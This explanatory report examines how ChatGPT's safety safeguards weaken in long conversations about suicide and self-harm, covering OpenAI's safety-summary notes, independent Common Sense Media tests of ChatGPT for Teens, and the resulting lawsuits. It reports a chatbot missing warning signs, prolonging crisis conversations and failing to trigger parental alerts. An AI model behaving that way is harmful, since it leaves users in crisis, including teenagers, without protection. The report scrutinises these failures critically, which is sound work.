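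The 95% figure could still leave a substantial risk, depending on whether it refers to replies or whole conversations. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable and failures were independent, 64% of conversations with 20 such replies would contain at least one bad reply. If 95% of whole conversations were acceptable, 5% would contain a bad reply. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified the problematic conversations. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

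### Notes that carry a warning forward

Retraining can't help a model respond to a warning sign from an earlier chat that isn't in its context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced safety summaries to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Like re-injection, the summaries put important information back into the context, but they describe the user's situation instead of repeating a rule.

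The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the history it should consider and how long the information should remain relevant. OpenAI does not use the notes for general personalization and keeps them for a limited time, so ChatGPT may have no note if a crisis returns months later.

OpenAI introduced the notes together with new rules and training to help ChatGPT recognize danger that develops gradually. The company tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The post reports only the improvements, not the rates before or after, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

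The improvements limit what the starting rates could have been. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses became 1.5 times as large, the old share was at most 100 / 1.5 ≈ 67%, because the new one can't exceed 100%. The table applies this reading to all four results. Its last column shows what the new rate would be if the old one were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible old rate | New rate if the old one was 50% |
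|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 58% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 70% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 76% |

On this reading, the earlier system failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use was probably much lower. If OpenAI meant instead that the number of failures fell by 50%, the old rate could have been anything. The results for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. (That they include 39% and 52%, like the results from October 2025, appears to be a coincidence.)

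It is also unclear how much the notes contributed. They are mainly meant to carry information between conversations, so the gains within one long conversation probably came mostly from the new training. The gains across conversations could have come from the notes, from training the model to use them, or from both. Testing the retrained model with the notes switched off would separate these effects.

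In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger, and the user might never learn why. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes, which suggests that such mistakes do not often harm everyday conversations.

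### Independent tests of the safeguards for teenagers

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that evaluates technology for families, has tested chatbots with simulated teenage users. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to clear mental health prompts in short exchanges. In longer conversations, they missed scattered warning signs and became distracted, and their safeguards weakened. These findings independently support OpenAI's statement from August, although the tests can't separate the effect of length from the effect of subtler clues in longer conversations.

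In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with additional protections for users under 18. Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and in October its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk." The product reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had become worse since the launch. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the organization recommends that teenagers not use it.

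The parental alerts are the most relevant result because they are supposed to lead to action when ChatGPT detects a risk. OpenAI's policy is to notify parents in the rare cases when its system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. Common Sense Media's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. If there were 13 accounts and each had the same independent chance of producing an alert, that chance was probably below about 21%.

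The testers stated the danger openly, so a long conversation can't have hidden it, but they could not see what happened inside OpenAI. The filter may have missed the messages, or it may have flagged them and the reviewers may have decided against an alert. New accounts might also give reviewers too little history to judge how serious the danger was. The result is the same for a parent, but OpenAI would need to know which step failed before it could fix the problem.

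Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT for Teens kept inviting users to continue chatting during simulated crises, although it asked fewer of the follow-up questions that chatbots often use to prolong a conversation. OpenAI disputes the findings and argues that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the tests used real accounts, so they covered the product that teenagers use. Simulated users may still behave differently from real teenagers in distress, and OpenAI may be able to recognize some of those differences.

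### The lawsuits

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case and one brought by Brooks. The cases were still at an early stage in August, a year after the Raines sued, when the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

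More lawsuits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private cases that will probably join the same proceeding, as well as separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. That accusation does not depend on whether a safeguard weakened during a long conversation.

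The California cases could provide much better evidence on how well ChatGPT's safety filters hold up in long conversations. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI has given the court Adam Raine's full chat history under seal. That history and OpenAI's internal records could show whether ChatGPT's answers became less safe over the months he used it, when the filters flagged a message, and what the system did next.
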